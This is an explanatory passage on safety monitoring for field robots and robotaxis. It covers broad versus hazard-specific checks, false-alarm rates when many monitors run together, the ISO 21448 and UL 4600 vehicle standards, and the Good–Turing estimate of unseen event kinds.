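Human interventions can reveal problems for which no sensor exists. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists a rising number of interventions as a sign of gradual decline, along with weaker grasps and safety software that steps in more often. Suppose operators normally intervene twice per 100 km, then intervene six times in the next 100 km. If interventions are independent, six or more would happen by chance only about 1.7 per cent of the time. The increase is worth investigating, but a more cautious new operator could also explain it.

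The best argument for broad checks is that they work without a list of causes. Nobody has to foresee that netting will wrap around an axle, because the netting raises the energy the robot uses per metre anyway. But broad checks can detect a hazard very late. A progress check fails only once the robot is lying in the drainage ditch, and Waymo's car in San Antonio would have failed such a check only after it entered the water.

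Specific checks are worth the effort for hazards that can cause fast or irreversible harm, such as a drop, deep water or a person in the way. They also make the response easier to choose, because the right response to a ditch is to stop, while an alarm about energy use could have many causes. For slow or recoverable problems, a few broad checks probably protect better than a long list of specific ones, as long as someone has time to find the cause.

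### Why not monitor everything?

If engineers can't predict which variable will reveal the next hazard, it is tempting to put an alarm on all of them. Suppose the orchard robot has 50 monitors, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any hour. If they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an hour is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 4.9 per cent. In an eight-hour day it is 33 per cent, and a farm with 20 such robots gets about one false alarm an hour.

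Several monitors may use the same camera, so they may not be independent. Their false alarms then tend to occur together, which makes a given hour less likely to contain any than if the monitors were independent. With 50 monitors that each have a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm in an hour, the chance of at least one can't exceed 50 × 0.1 = 5 per cent, whether or not the monitors are independent.

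Engineers could make every monitor less sensitive to bring the combined false-alarm rate back to 0.1 per cent an hour. Each monitor could then have only a 0.002 per cent chance of a false alarm each hour. If each makes one check an hour and its readings follow a bell curve, its threshold has to rise from about 3.3 to 4.3 standard deviations. A fault that shifts a reading by four standard deviations would then trigger an alarm in 40 per cent of checks instead of 76 per cent. Each added monitor therefore makes the others slightly worse at detecting faults, unless the engineers accept more false alarms.

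Another option is to stop the robot only when two monitors raise an alarm in the same hour. With 50 independent monitors, this happens by chance in about 0.12 per cent of hours, so false alarms would rarely stop the robot. But a hazard that disturbs only one monitored variable would never stop the robot by itself. Motor wear, for example, disturbs only the energy per metre.

The case for monitoring everything is much stronger if "monitoring" means recording. Recording a measurement interrupts nobody, and engineers can search the records after an incident for signs they had not thought to check. The robot can reserve automatic stops for a handful of urgent hazards, report slower trends daily, and log the rest. Storage and data links still limit how much the robot can record and send, especially in space. A log is also useful only after an incident, so it does more to protect later robots than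 the one that recorded it.

### What two vehicle standards require

ISO 21448 (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization, is one of two road-vehicle standards that deal directly with hazards developers did not foresee. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian in glare. It also covers misuse that developers could reasonably foresee.

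ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For known hazardous scenarios, developers have to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They can't list the unknown ones, so they have to look for them, for instance with long test drives and varied simulations, and provide evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to set up a process for monitoring the vehicles in use, because some hazardous scenarios will be discovered only after release. For example, if developers didn't anticipate flooded roads and a robotaxi gets stuck on one, that scenario becomes known, provided that the company records the event and acts on it.

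UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its third edition (2023) requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Developers must support this argument with safety performance indicators, which compare measurements with thresholds to show whether the argument's claims still hold. This resembles Leveson's idea of monitoring assumptions. The standard doesn't set the same pass marks for all vehicles, so developers can meet their own indicators too easily by choosing weak claims or loose thresholds. Independent assessment is meant to guard against this.

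For example, a robotaxi company might claim that its cars enter no more than one in 10,000 of the impassable flooded roads they encounter. If a car enters one of the first 50 such roads, the claim is in serious doubt. As with Tesla's crash records, the count must include cases that the cars' own monitors missed.

Field records can also give a rough idea of how much remains unknown. A method that the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed estimates the chance that the next event will be of a kind nobody has seen before:

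chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of events

Suppose operators have stepped in 200 times to help the orchard robots. They sort these interventions into 30 kinds, 12 of which have occurred only once. The chance that the next intervention will be of a new kind is then about 12/200, or 6 per cent. If this figure falls over several months, new kinds of intervention are probably becoming rarer in that orchard.

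The estimate doesn't indicate how serious a new kind of event would be, and it depends on how finely the operators sort events into kinds. It also assumes that future conditions resemble past ones. If the farm sends the robots to a steep orchard in winter, 6 per cent may be far too low.
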